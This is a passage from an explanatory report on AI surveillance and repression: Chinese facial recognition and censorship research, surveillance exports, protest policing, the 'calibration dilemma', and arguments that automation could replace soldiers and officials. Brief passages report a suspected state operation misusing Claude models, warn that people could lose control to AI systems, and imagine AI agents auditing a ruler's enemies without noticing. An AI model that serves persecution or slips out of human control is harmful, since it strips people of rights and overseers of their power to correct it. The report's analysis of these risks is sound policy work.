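Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test whether unrest causes the purchases. Their main weather-based estimates were 0.35 to 0.38 of a standard deviation, larger than the original 0.2, but they depend partly on a random division of the data. Across 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the original.

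Unlike the weather, the amount of software is a choice, and a prefecture that bought a lot of it may also have recruited more informants or given protesters longer sentences. Beraja and colleagues found no clear effect from software bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, so the result probably does not reflect a generally modern or well-run local government. Accounting for police recruitment also barely changed the result. These checks cannot rule out the effects of every other measure the police took at the same time, and the simplest version of the estimate is only borderline statistically significant.

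A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the best evidence that automated surveillance reduces how many people a ruler needs in order to watch the population. But the evidence covers only new recruits, and someone still has to arrest the people the software identifies.

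Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is only one part of the Chinese state's ability to coerce people, and not yet the main reason for the country's political stability. They did not study welfare, and Xu's evidence on social spending comes from an earlier generation of surveillance, so nobody has yet shown that facial recognition leads governments to spend less on the population. Xu's theory predicts that it should have this effect if it makes organisers easier to find.

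Police purchases also help improve the technology. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) suggests that a cycle could develop in which surveillance produces data that companies use to train better software, and the government uses that software to collect more data.

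### Language models in policing and censorship

People could evade the Golden Shield's keyword searches by using a nickname or posting a picture. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can interpret whole sentences and often images. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in *The Party's AI* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party uses these models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to the Human Rights Foundation, the institute also found that Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text.

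Censorship can reduce a government's need to arrest critics or spend on welfare, because it keeps discontented people from learning how many others feel the same way. An interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes how the Chinese state makes critical posts less visible on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, while promoting "positive energy".

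By 2026, AI was becoming a routine part of Chinese policing. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) describes a growing reliance on "intelligentization", the official term for bringing AI into security work, and warns that it could create new vulnerabilities. In June, patrol robots with all-round cameras were monitoring a park in Beijing. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes plans for an AI "City Brain" in Hong Kong. It also reports that the American company Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that misused the company's Claude models. Foreign AI may therefore be useful to a security service even if the developer tries to prevent such use.

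These accounts show what the authorities are adopting, but they do not measure the effect of these tools on protests or budgets. A test like Xu's would be harder today because new software can reach the whole country at once, which would leave no counties without it for comparison.

Better information does not always make repression more selective. In Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants. Global Issues reports that police use its risk scores to detain people for patterns of behaviour instead of particular crimes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) found that simple rules, not advanced predictions, determined whom the police detained.

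The result was mass detention, whereas Xu's theory predicts that the state will carefully select a few radicals. The authorities in Xinjiang treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of danger, so the more data they collected, the more people they suspected. Surveillance helps a ruler spare moderates from arrest only if he wants to tell them apart from radicals.

### Exports of surveillance systems

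China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to a summary of the Australian institute's findings quoted in *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025). The best-documented supplier is the telecommunications company Huawei, which had 153 recorded projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. By 2019, its "Safe City" systems, which send video from street cameras to police command centres, were operating in about 700 cities.

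Autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei equipment, after controlling for other differences. Populous and poor countries, and those already receiving Chinese aid, were the most likely to get it. Huawei's equipment is often cheap and good, and most of it has ordinary uses, so buying it does not show that a government is planning repression. Chinese exports of facial recognition, by contrast, go disproportionately to autocracies that have had unrest.

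After the equipment arrived, autocracies filtered the internet more, shut it down more often and monitored social media more closely than similar countries without the equipment. Democracies that received it showed no clear change. Each increase in autocracies equalled about 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts also rose in autocracies, by about 10 per cent of that gap.

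These figures come from ratings by country experts, who might assume that Chinese involvement leads to repression. But Chinese aid, Chinese weapons and better internet access in general had no similar effect on the ratings, so biased ratings and the spread of the internet are less likely explanations. The estimates do not cover social spending, so it is unknown whether the buyers also cut welfare.

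Surveillance equipment may be of little use to a government without people trained to use it, and some suppliers provide staff as well. In Uganda in 2018, Huawei engineers reportedly helped the police read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. Huawei denied this. The following year, Ugandan security forces ordered a facial recognition system from the company for $126 million.

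### Facial recognition at protests

Moscow offers an example of the preventive arrests in Xu's theory. The city introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system in the metro, as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting, according to Sania and colleagues. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, reports that Russian authorities use the technology to keep past protesters away from new demonstrations.

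Stopping organisers before they reach a protest may be much cheaper than policing a crowd. If 1,000 people would follow 20 experienced organisers into the street, stopping those 20 at ticket barriers takes a few dozen officers and no riot police. Few officers then have to decide whether to fire on a crowd. However, the arrests do not prove that the system prevented protests, because Russia also punishes protesters with heavy fines and long prison terms.

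After Mahsa Amini died in police custody in September 2022, many women in Iran stopped wearing headscarves in protest. In April 2023, the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify these women. It is less clear how much they have used facial recognition to identify people at street demonstrations. Surveillance did not prevent the unrest that began in December 2025, and the government ended up relying on men willing to shoot. Cutting off the internet in January 2026 made protests harder to coordinate but also gave the police less to monitor.

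Democratic governments also use facial recognition on protesters. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports that Indian police scanned crowds from vans with 360-degree cameras during mass youth protests in 2026 over leaked exam papers. Activists have asked the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court to declare this unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) cites a report that Indian police have also used facial recognition to arrest people on their way to protests.

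In Hungary, a 2025 law allowed the authorities to use facial recognition to identify and fine anyone who took part in a Pride march. Organisers faced up to a year in prison (CIVICUS Lens, *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society*). British police planned to use live facial recognition at protests in May 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch argued in its *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) that this would put many people off expressing their views.

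Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (October 2026) is the broadest recent survey. It covers facial recognition, spyware, social media monitoring, and the interception of communications and extraction of phone data. Privacy International found that both democracies and autocracies use these tools against activists and journalists, often without a clear legal basis or independent oversight. It also explains in EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026) that some governments ban face coverings at protests so that cameras can identify people.

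Privacy International concludes that surveillance has a "chilling effect", meaning that people give up lawful activities because they fear reprisals. This is plausible, and it would help a ruler, because people who stay at home out of fear do not need to be detained. But the evidence is a collection of cases, which can show how governments use a technology but not how many protesters it deters. Beraja and colleagues' estimate for China is more useful for that, although it comes from a single country.

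The survey and the evidence on Huawei can both be right about democracies, because some may misuse surveillance technology even if democracies on average do not become more repressive after buying it. Courts, journalists and opposition parties can also limit its use, as the Indian activists hope to do.

Elections also affect whether surveillance can replace welfare. An autocrat who has arrested the organisers can neglect the moderates, because they are unlikely to revolt without leaders. An elected government still needs the moderates' votes, so it could lose the next election if it closes their clinics, even if nobody protests. Elections protect moderates less where the government can rig the vote or keep its rivals off the ballot, and Xu expects the theory to apply to autocracies that hold such elections.

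## What surveillance gets wrong and how people respond

Real surveillance systems also flag people who were never going to protest, a kind of error that the example of the town with 10 radicals left out. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance*, an analysis of about 76,000 Chinese procurement notices from 2004 to 2020, describes two counties in Gansu province that wanted software to give everyone it filmed a daily risk score. A person would score points for entering an area for the first time, for appearing in a "high-risk zone", or for arriving and not leaving again. A grandmother staying with her family for a month could score points for the first and last of these.

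### False alarms and missed opponents

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the police act on it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that this forces an autocrat to choose between two kinds of error. If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also harass more harmless people, who may turn against the regime. If it is high, they harass fewer harmless people but miss more opponents. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argues that more data or better engineering will not remove it.

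The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults would organise a protest. At a loose setting, the software flags 90 per cent of the organisers and 1 per cent of everyone else, compared with 60 per cent and 0.1 per cent at a strict setting.

| Setting | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
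|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Strict | 600 | 400 | About 10,000 | 1 in 18 |

The loose setting finds 300 more organisers than the strict one but flags about 90,000 more innocent people. It is worthwhile for the ruler only if missing an organiser harms him at least 300 times as much as a false alarm. A false alarm does him almost no harm if an officer just glances at a file. But if it puts a bus driver in prison for a month, it uses a cell, and the ruler loses a month of the driver's work and probably the loyalty of the driver's family.

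False alarms can also create opponents. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos* that a system might identify 100 people who threaten the regime along with 100,000 who do not, and that the regime's treatment of the 100,000 may turn some of them into threats. If one in a hundred of the innocent people flagged at the loose setting began organising, the country would gain 1,000 organisers, more than the 900 the police had caught. If only one in a thousand did, it would gain 100, and the ruler would be far safer than before. The true proportion is unknown, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on it.

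False alarms also affect whether surveillance can replace welfare. In the town example, a ruler whose police found the radicals 90 per cent of the time saved 400 a year by relying on arrests instead of welfare. If false alarms cost him more than that in wasted police work, lost taxes and new enemies, he would do better to keep paying for welfare.

### The blank-paper protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect autocrats to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". A government tightens its controls around a sensitive event, angers too many people, abruptly loosens the controls, then tightens them again when new opponents appear. Their main example is the end of zero-covid, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns.

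Local officials rigidly enforced China's zero-COVID policy for nearly three years, partly through phone apps that gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code. In late November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where many people held up blank sheets of paper to show dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

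The political scientist Minxin Pei (2022) called China's late 2022 protests the largest and most politically charged since 1989, and noted that the Communist Party apparently did not see them coming despite its vast surveillance system. The protests are a problem for the theory that moderates stay at home once the police have removed the organisers, because the movement was decentralised and had few organisers to remove. Surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards, when people in Beijing reported that officers had called them and knew their phones had been near a protest.

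The protests may have hastened the end of zero-covid, but they were probably not the only reason for it, because the government had already begun to relax the policy. The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) notes that the health commission relaxed testing rules on 7 November, shortened quarantines on 11 November and issued further guidance on home isolation on 19 November. The government also had other strong reasons to change course. The economy was suffering, and Fortune (2022) reported that Foxconn, which makes iPhones, blamed disruption at a locked-down factory for part of a 29 per cent fall in its monthly revenue. The virus was also spreading despite the restrictions. According to the China Leadership Monitor, reported infections doubled within a week of late October and had quadrupled by mid-November.

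The case also may not fit the calibration dilemma well. Health codes estimated the risk of infection, not disloyalty, and lockdowns confined whole districts regardless of residents' codes. The government then dropped a health policy but did not loosen its surveillance of dissidents. The protests show that controls can provoke a backlash when they burden almost everyone, including the regime's supporters, but are weaker evidence that political risk scores would do the same.

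Anastasopoulos also cites protests over failing banks in Henan province earlier that year, which did involve political control. ChinaFile's *The Beginning of the End for Zero-COVID?* reports that the authorities turned bank customers' health codes red, which effectively barred them from going anywhere. After a public outcry, the city of Zhengzhou punished several officials. Officials had changed the codes on purpose to stop a protest, so this was not a software error. The episode shows that people resent visible abuse of a system they must use every day, even if it is accurate.

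Official rules are further evidence of the dilemma. Since March 2022, large Chinese platforms have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and to report changes to them. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret this as a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. But these rules cover what platforms show their users, so they reveal little about how the police set thresholds for arrest.

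### Self-censorship and doctored figures

People who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from surveillance software. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. A censorship program learns to recognize dissent from examples, but frightened people write few of them. When a crisis suddenly makes people speak openly, the program has to classify language that was rare in its examples.

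Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested automated censorship. Yang used a Chinese social media company's own model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Automated censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises. Training the censorship program on more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

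Data from foreign platforms cannot fully teach China's censorship systems to recognize coded language. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) notes that people on Weibo use puns, homophones and cultural references that seldom appear on foreign platforms. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly to avoid giving the censors examples of coded language.

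Large language models may have less trouble than the model Yang used, because they learn from text from all over the world. But Chinese companies must stop their models from discussing forbidden subjects, which could make them worse at recognising dissent. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed two political scientists, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who had trouble with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It refused to answer some of Roberts's questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. When Pan asked it about a family visit to the Great Wall, Mao Zedong came up and the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. These are anecdotes, but Pan's is a clear example of a false alarm.

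Self-censorship is less of a problem for facial recognition, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. A ruler may therefore be good at identifying people who have already protested but poor at predicting who will protest next. Gehlbach and colleagues found that such ignorance does not always endanger him.

Officials can distort the data too. A local leader whose promotion depends on calm has reason to play down signs of unrest, and Anastasopoulos argues that software trained on such reports becomes less reliable over time. Officials may have adjusted the infection figures, for example. The China Leadership Monitor calls it plausible that the health commission under-reported cases around the party congress of October 2022, since the numbers began to climb soon after it ended. But local authorities may also have relaxed their restrictions then, which would have caused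 a real rise in cases.

Automation could reduce this kind of deception. Roberts pointed out that a government relying on machines depends less on people whose interests differ from its own. A county leader can leave a protest out of a report more easily than out of a video feed that goes straight to Beijing. In 2020, ChinaFile found that local systems were an unfinished patchwork and that officials were buying software to connect them, so Beijing could not then bypass local officials everywhere.

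### Deterred, angry or indifferent

Whether surveillance creates opponents depends on how people react when they know about it. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran the same experiment on two groups of Chinese internet users in 2023, one of 1,049 people and one of 1,084. Everyone read that surveillance helps prevent crime and control disease. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens, to suppress dissent, or both. One example of suppression was the bank customers' health codes. All participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

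| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading about both monitoring and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | About 3.3 | −0.14 |
| Tracking of phone locations | About 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysis of phone use, including messages | About 2.2 | −0.22 |

Most participants accepted cameras even after learning what else the state did with them. Support for monitoring phones was much lower and also fell further. A drop of 0.27 is equivalent to about one person in four moving down a single step, for instance from "support" to "oppose". Some people may have concealed their opposition even in an anonymous survey, so true support could be lower. The participants were also mostly young, and the experiment measured their stated support, not whether they would resist.

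Surveillance can deter people from political action even when it angers them. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life because they feared the state would single them out for punishment. But digital surveillance did less damage to the regime's legitimacy and to people's trust in one another, which Xu attributes to the absence of a human agent prying into their lives. Xu found a similar pattern in national survey data and in reactions to the tighter digital controls that followed the 2015 explosions in Tianjin. If this is right, a ruler who replaces informants with software can deter people just as well while losing less legitimacy.

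Many people seem to regard some surveillance as a benefit, or at least as normal. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, which ChinaFile cites, about two thirds of participants agreed that facial recognition had made places such as stations and campuses safer. Over half also worried that someone could track their movements. Participants chose to take part, so these proportions may not hold for China as a whole.

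People who overestimate what surveillance technology can do may stay at home rather than protest, even if nobody is watching them. In the University of Georgia paper *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect fear to fade once people learn how often the software fails. That is plausible for someone who has used a nickname to get past a censor. But a person who learns that the police wrongly flag 100,000 people may become more frightened, because behaving well no longer guarantees safety.

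Surveillance has not stopped people in China from protesting. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that incidents of dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor have kept rising as digital controls have grown. They suggest that surveillance makes organising harder but does nothing about the unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water that people protest about. They acknowledge that there might have been even more protests without it. The rise is therefore compatible with the evidence that police facial recognition reduces local unrest, since growing grievances may have increased protest by more than the technology reduced it.

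### Can a ruler live with the errors?

Better software could reduce both kinds of error at once. In the country of 10 million adults, a system that caught 95 per cent of organisers and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of everyone else would find 950 organisers and flag about 1,000 innocent people. The ruler would still have to choose a threshold, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, but the choice would matter much less.

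Yang's program became more accurate when it learned from uncensored posts, which is some evidence that such improvement is possible. The same experiment shows that a large quantity of data is not enough by itself. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang also argues that new algorithms and more computing power alone cannot solve the problem. Some errors would remain even with excellent data. Many of the people who joined the protests in November 2022 may not have known a week earlier that they would, so no record of their past behaviour could have identified them reliably.

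A ruler can also have officers check the people the software flags. Spending an hour on each of the roughly 101,000 people flagged at the loose setting would occupy about 50 officers for a year. If they cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people but also mistakenly cleared 10 per cent of the organisers, 810 organisers and about 5,000 innocent people would remain. That is more organisers and fewer innocent people than the strict setting flags.

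Governments do use such checks. Law reports that Chinese censorship software makes the first pass and human reviewers decide ambiguous cases. He also cites leaked documents about systems that China exports, in which analysts review alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity. This is good evidence that human checks are common, but it does not show how many errors they correct. Reviewers have reason to approve whatever the software suggests, because they may lose their jobs for clearing a future protester but probably not for confirming a false alarm. They may also be overwhelmed in a crisis, when alerts multiply. The ruler also depends on officials to act on the alerts, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that they can shirk or disobey.

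Finally, a ruler may tolerate many false alarms because they may do him little harm, even when they ruin the lives of the people flagged. Xinjiang is the nearest thing to a test, since mass detention there did not lead to a large revolt. Most of the detainees belonged to minorities with little influence in the rest of China, whereas zero-covid confined factory workers, students and officials' own families across the country. These are only two cases, and the government had other reasons to end zero-covid, but they suggest that a ruler can tolerate far more false alarms when they fall on an isolated group than when they fall on the people whose work and loyalty he needs.

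## The argument that machines could replace soldiers (2014–2026)

Surveillance software can tell a ruler whom to arrest, but somebody still has to go and arrest them. If a crowd gathers anyway, he needs soldiers or police who will disperse it. Arendt thought in 1969 that only robot soldiers could end this dependence, and since 2014 several writers have argued that governments may soon have them. Their combined argument has six premises and a conclusion:

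1. Rulers have always needed many people to use force for them, and those people could refuse.
2. Armed machines will become cheaper than soldiers.
3. A ruler does not have to buy a machine's loyalty, and it will not refuse his orders.
4. Machines linked to surveillance systems can stop opponents before a crowd forms.
5. Governments will feel strong pressure to automate, whether or not they want to become more repressive.
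6. AI can also do the work of officials and taxpayers, who then lose the influence that their work gave them.
7. A ruler could therefore take more, provide less and govern with the consent of very few people.

La Boétie and Hume already believed the first premise, and the evidence on soldiers who refused orders gives it some support. The other premises are mostly predictions.

### Cheaper than infantry

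The premise about cost comes from the economist Noah Smith's *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014). Smith argued that noblemen who had trained all their lives to fight on horseback dominated medieval battlefields until guns let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot one of them off his horse. After that, winning wars depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao had to win many of them over. Smith expected this period to end when robot armies became cheaper than infantry at any scale, after which the few could do what they liked to the many, regardless of public opinion.

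Smith compared such a country to Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments are funded largely by natural resources but still spend heavily to prevent rebellion. He asked what they would do once repression became much cheaper. The Saudi handouts of 2011 suggest that he was right to worry. Because of oil, King Abdullah did not need his subjects' taxes, but he still promised them large sums when he had reason to fear them. Robot soldiers could remove that fear, and with it such a ruler's remaining reason to treat people well.

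Low cost alone does not favour rulers. Orwell's rule implies that a cheap, simple weapon should help the population, and cheap commercial drones helped rebels in Myanmar overrun many army positions in late 2023. The more important change would be a ruler's ability to turn money directly into force. The population's main advantage is its size, which counts for less if using force no longer requires many people.

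### Weapons that never ask for a raise

The political scientist Heather Roff added the premise about loyalty in 2016, on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. At the time, most writers on autonomous weapons were debating whether the weapons would make war more or less humane. Roff expected them to spread worldwide and thought authoritarian governments would want them mainly for use at home.

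Roff started from selectorate theory. Police and militias take some of the money that a ruler spends on his winning coalition, and he has to worry about their discontent. Weapons that could find people by their faces, movements and online posts would do the same work without wages. Roff thought the remaining members of the coalition might then obey out of fear for their own safety, so the ruler could pay them less too.

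Roff answered two objections. The first is that a ruler needs a large bureaucracy, whose members want something in return. Roff accepted this but pointed out that every past system of terror had relied on people, who are corruptible and fickle, so nobody has seen how a system without them would work. That is a fair reply to the claim that history rules the idea out, but it also means there is no direct historical evidence for it. The second objection is that people eventually rise up against terror. Roff replied that whether they do depends on the regime's technology and on whether it has oil or foreign aid to live on.

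A reader's comment under the post describes a version that needs much less technology. Riot-control robots might still need human operators, but there would be fewer of them, all of whom could work in a handful of buildings. Digital records would show which operators had hesitated, and a few armed loyalists could supervise many unarmed operators. The robots could also use less lethal force because no officer's life would be in danger, and fewer deaths would leave the opposition with fewer martyrs.

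### Officials and taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extended the argument to almost everyone a state depends on, including the people who pay taxes and run offices as well as those who carry guns. Security forces restrain a government in two ways. Their members can refuse particular orders, and the government must avoid harming them, or the part of the population they come from, so badly that they overthrow it or let others do so. Automation could weaken both restraints, and AI might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

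Kulveit and colleagues also explained why this could happen without anyone planning it. A country that keeps humans in its army and ministries may fall behind rivals that do not. Software works day and night, and if its owners can control it, it does not take bribes or build up a power base of its own. Crime might fall and public services improve, so people might not notice until later that protest no longer had any effect. (The paper also warns that people could lose control to the AI systems themselves, which is a different danger from a ruler who controls them.)

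Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government can stay responsive without depending heavily on ordinary taxes. Their argument is strongest for countries without elections and courts that can already restrain the government.

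*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post by an OpenAI employee on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that a ruler may not need robots. East Germany needed informants amounting to one per cent of its population, in addition to its secret police staff. AI agents could do such work without leaking documents or disobeying an illegal order. The post gives the hypothetical example of a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might be well behaved and still not realise why it had to audit a particular person, whereas a human auditor may work it out after going home and reading the news.

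This form of automation is the closest to what existing technology can do, because it needs only software. It would help a government harass its opponents one at a time, for example through tax audits, but it would not clear a crowd of protesters from a square.

### What AI companies have written

The Fox Business article *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* quotes a 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that authoritarian governments would likely use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance unless developers gave individuals more power over the technology. He did not discuss soldiers.

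Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that those people often have limits. He argued that AI would remove this restraint. He feared four tools, according to The Decoder's summary of the essay, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He thought democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, but he found it harder to draw a line for weapons and strategic advice, because democracies might need both for defence.

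The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's concern about autocracies was too narrow, because the foundations of democracy would also weaken if states no longer needed people to fight, work or carry out policy.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. It states that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic's remedy is to train Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to shoot peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. If this worked, it would restore some of the lost restraint, but it could fail, as the imaginary tax audit shows, when the model cannot tell that it is being used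 for persecution.

A dispute with the Pentagon soon tested how far a company could limit a government's use of its models. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use. In February, Amodei refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He thought such weapons might eventually be vital for defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He also thought that, without proper oversight, they could not be trusted to show the judgment that professional troops show every day.

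OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Windows on Theory, the agreement rules out using the company's models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. The post describes it as unlikely that anyone would have run an armed drone on a large model in a distant data centre. The main reason to make a drone autonomous is that the enemy may jam its radio link, so the software has to run on the drone itself. If that is right, companies that make chatbots can do more to limit automated surveillance and paperwork than to limit automated shooting.

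These companies have a commercial interest in presenting AI as extraordinarily powerful, although Anthropic's refusal risked a valuable contract. In any case, their statements are arguments about the future, not evidence that any ruler has managed without soldiers.

### What the earlier models predict

In the example based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite had to tax everyone at 25 per cent and share out the proceeds to prevent a revolution that would destroy half of all income. Suppose that surveillance and drones raise the share destroyed from 0.5 to 0.6. A revolution would then leave each poor person with

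*(1 − 0.6) × 100 / 0.8 = 50*,

which is what they have already. They no longer have any reason to revolt, and the elite no longer has to pay them anything.

| Share of income a revolution destroys | What each poor person would have afterwards | Tax needed to prevent a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62.5 | 25% |
| 0.55 | 56.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.60 | 50 | None |

If a fleet of drones made a revolt more likely to fail, that would have the same effect as a revolution destroying another tenth of the country's income. Suppose a revolution still destroys only half of all income but may fail, and that failure would leave each poor person with 40. Even if the elite pays them nothing, the poor will then revolt only if they think their chance of winning is more than about 44 per cent. Machines could therefore end the transfer even if a revolt still had a reasonable chance of success.

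In the tax example, the ruler steals from his subjects, and there is a limit to what he can take that the redistribution example lacks. Without any threat of revolt, he could raise the rate from 30 to 50 per cent, but he would gain nothing by going higher, because the 25 he collects at 50 per cent is the most tax that his subjects' work can yield.

That would raise his revenue by only 4, so his choice depends on Smith's premise about cost. If soldiers and informers cost 6 a year, the ruler does better to leave taxes low, but he would buy machines that could do the same job for 3.

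Kulveit and colleagues' point about taxpayers weakens the limit but does not remove it. Suppose machines produce another 200 for the ruler. He still does best to tax people at 50 per cent, because collecting 25 from them is better than collecting nothing. But he has less reason to pay for their schools if educated workers add little to his revenue. Their farms and towns also use land and electricity. If machines could use those to earn him more than 25, he would gain by moving the people off the land, and the tax example includes nothing to prevent this.

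Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler who needs fewer supporters will spend less on public goods, but it does not always predict that he will keep more for himself. In the earlier example, however, he does keep more. With 100 million dollars and a selectorate of 100,000, he could keep 50 million if he needed 50,000 supporters and 99 million if he needed only 1,000. Machines that reduced the number he needed could therefore make him much richer.

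But suppose that only 2,000 people can run the machines and the ruler needs 1,000 of them. A rival would have to rehire many of the same people, so each operator who helped the rival would have an even chance of keeping their place. To match a rival's offers, the ruler would have to pay his 1,000 operators $50,000 each, or $50 million in total, so he would keep no more than before. The population would still lose its clinics, because private rewards would now suit his coalition better. On this theory, a ruler should prefer machines that almost anyone can operate.

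Roff suggests that an autocrat could frighten his coalition instead of paying it. This goes beyond the theory, which assumes that supporters can desert to a rival. Fear could replace payment only if he could watch and punish the people who run the machines as easily as he could everyone else.

### Remote control and autonomy

Most armed drones are still far from Arendt's robot soldiers. A person steers a remotely piloted drone and decides when to fire, and so can refuse. A person also picks the target for a partly autonomous drone, but the machine finishes the attack. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets itself.

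Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can follow a chosen target for the last part of the flight after jamming has cut the radio link. There is less evidence of full autonomy. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The drones were able to attack without a link to an operator, but it is unclear whether they did.

Automation could help a ruler long before his weapons became fully autonomous. Suppose that controlling a capital takes 500 armed drones in the air at all hours. If each drone needs its own pilot, three shifts require 1,500 pilots. If one person can approve targets for 20 drones, the three shifts require only 75 people. Going from 1,500 people to 75 may help the ruler more than going from 75 to none, because he could fill 75 places with relatives and old comrades.

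Armies have gone much further with drones than police forces have. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

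The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons for war, and does not mention domestic use. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also generally forbids the US Army to police civilians, although a president can bypass it by invoking the Insurrection Act. The memo gives little sign that machines will soon make people unnecessary, since one of its first deadlines was for creating military careers in robotics. But other governments may later buy or copy weapons the Pentagon developed for war, as they did with tanks.

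### Drones and robots at home

In the United States, police mainly use drones to watch people. In 2018, Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls, where they often arrive before officers. Many cities have copied it, and well over a thousand police departments now have drones. Federal border agents flew large Predator drones over protests in Minneapolis in 2020 and Los Angeles in 2025. The Predators were unarmed, but in 2015 North Dakota allowed its police to fit drones with weapons such as tear gas and Tasers.

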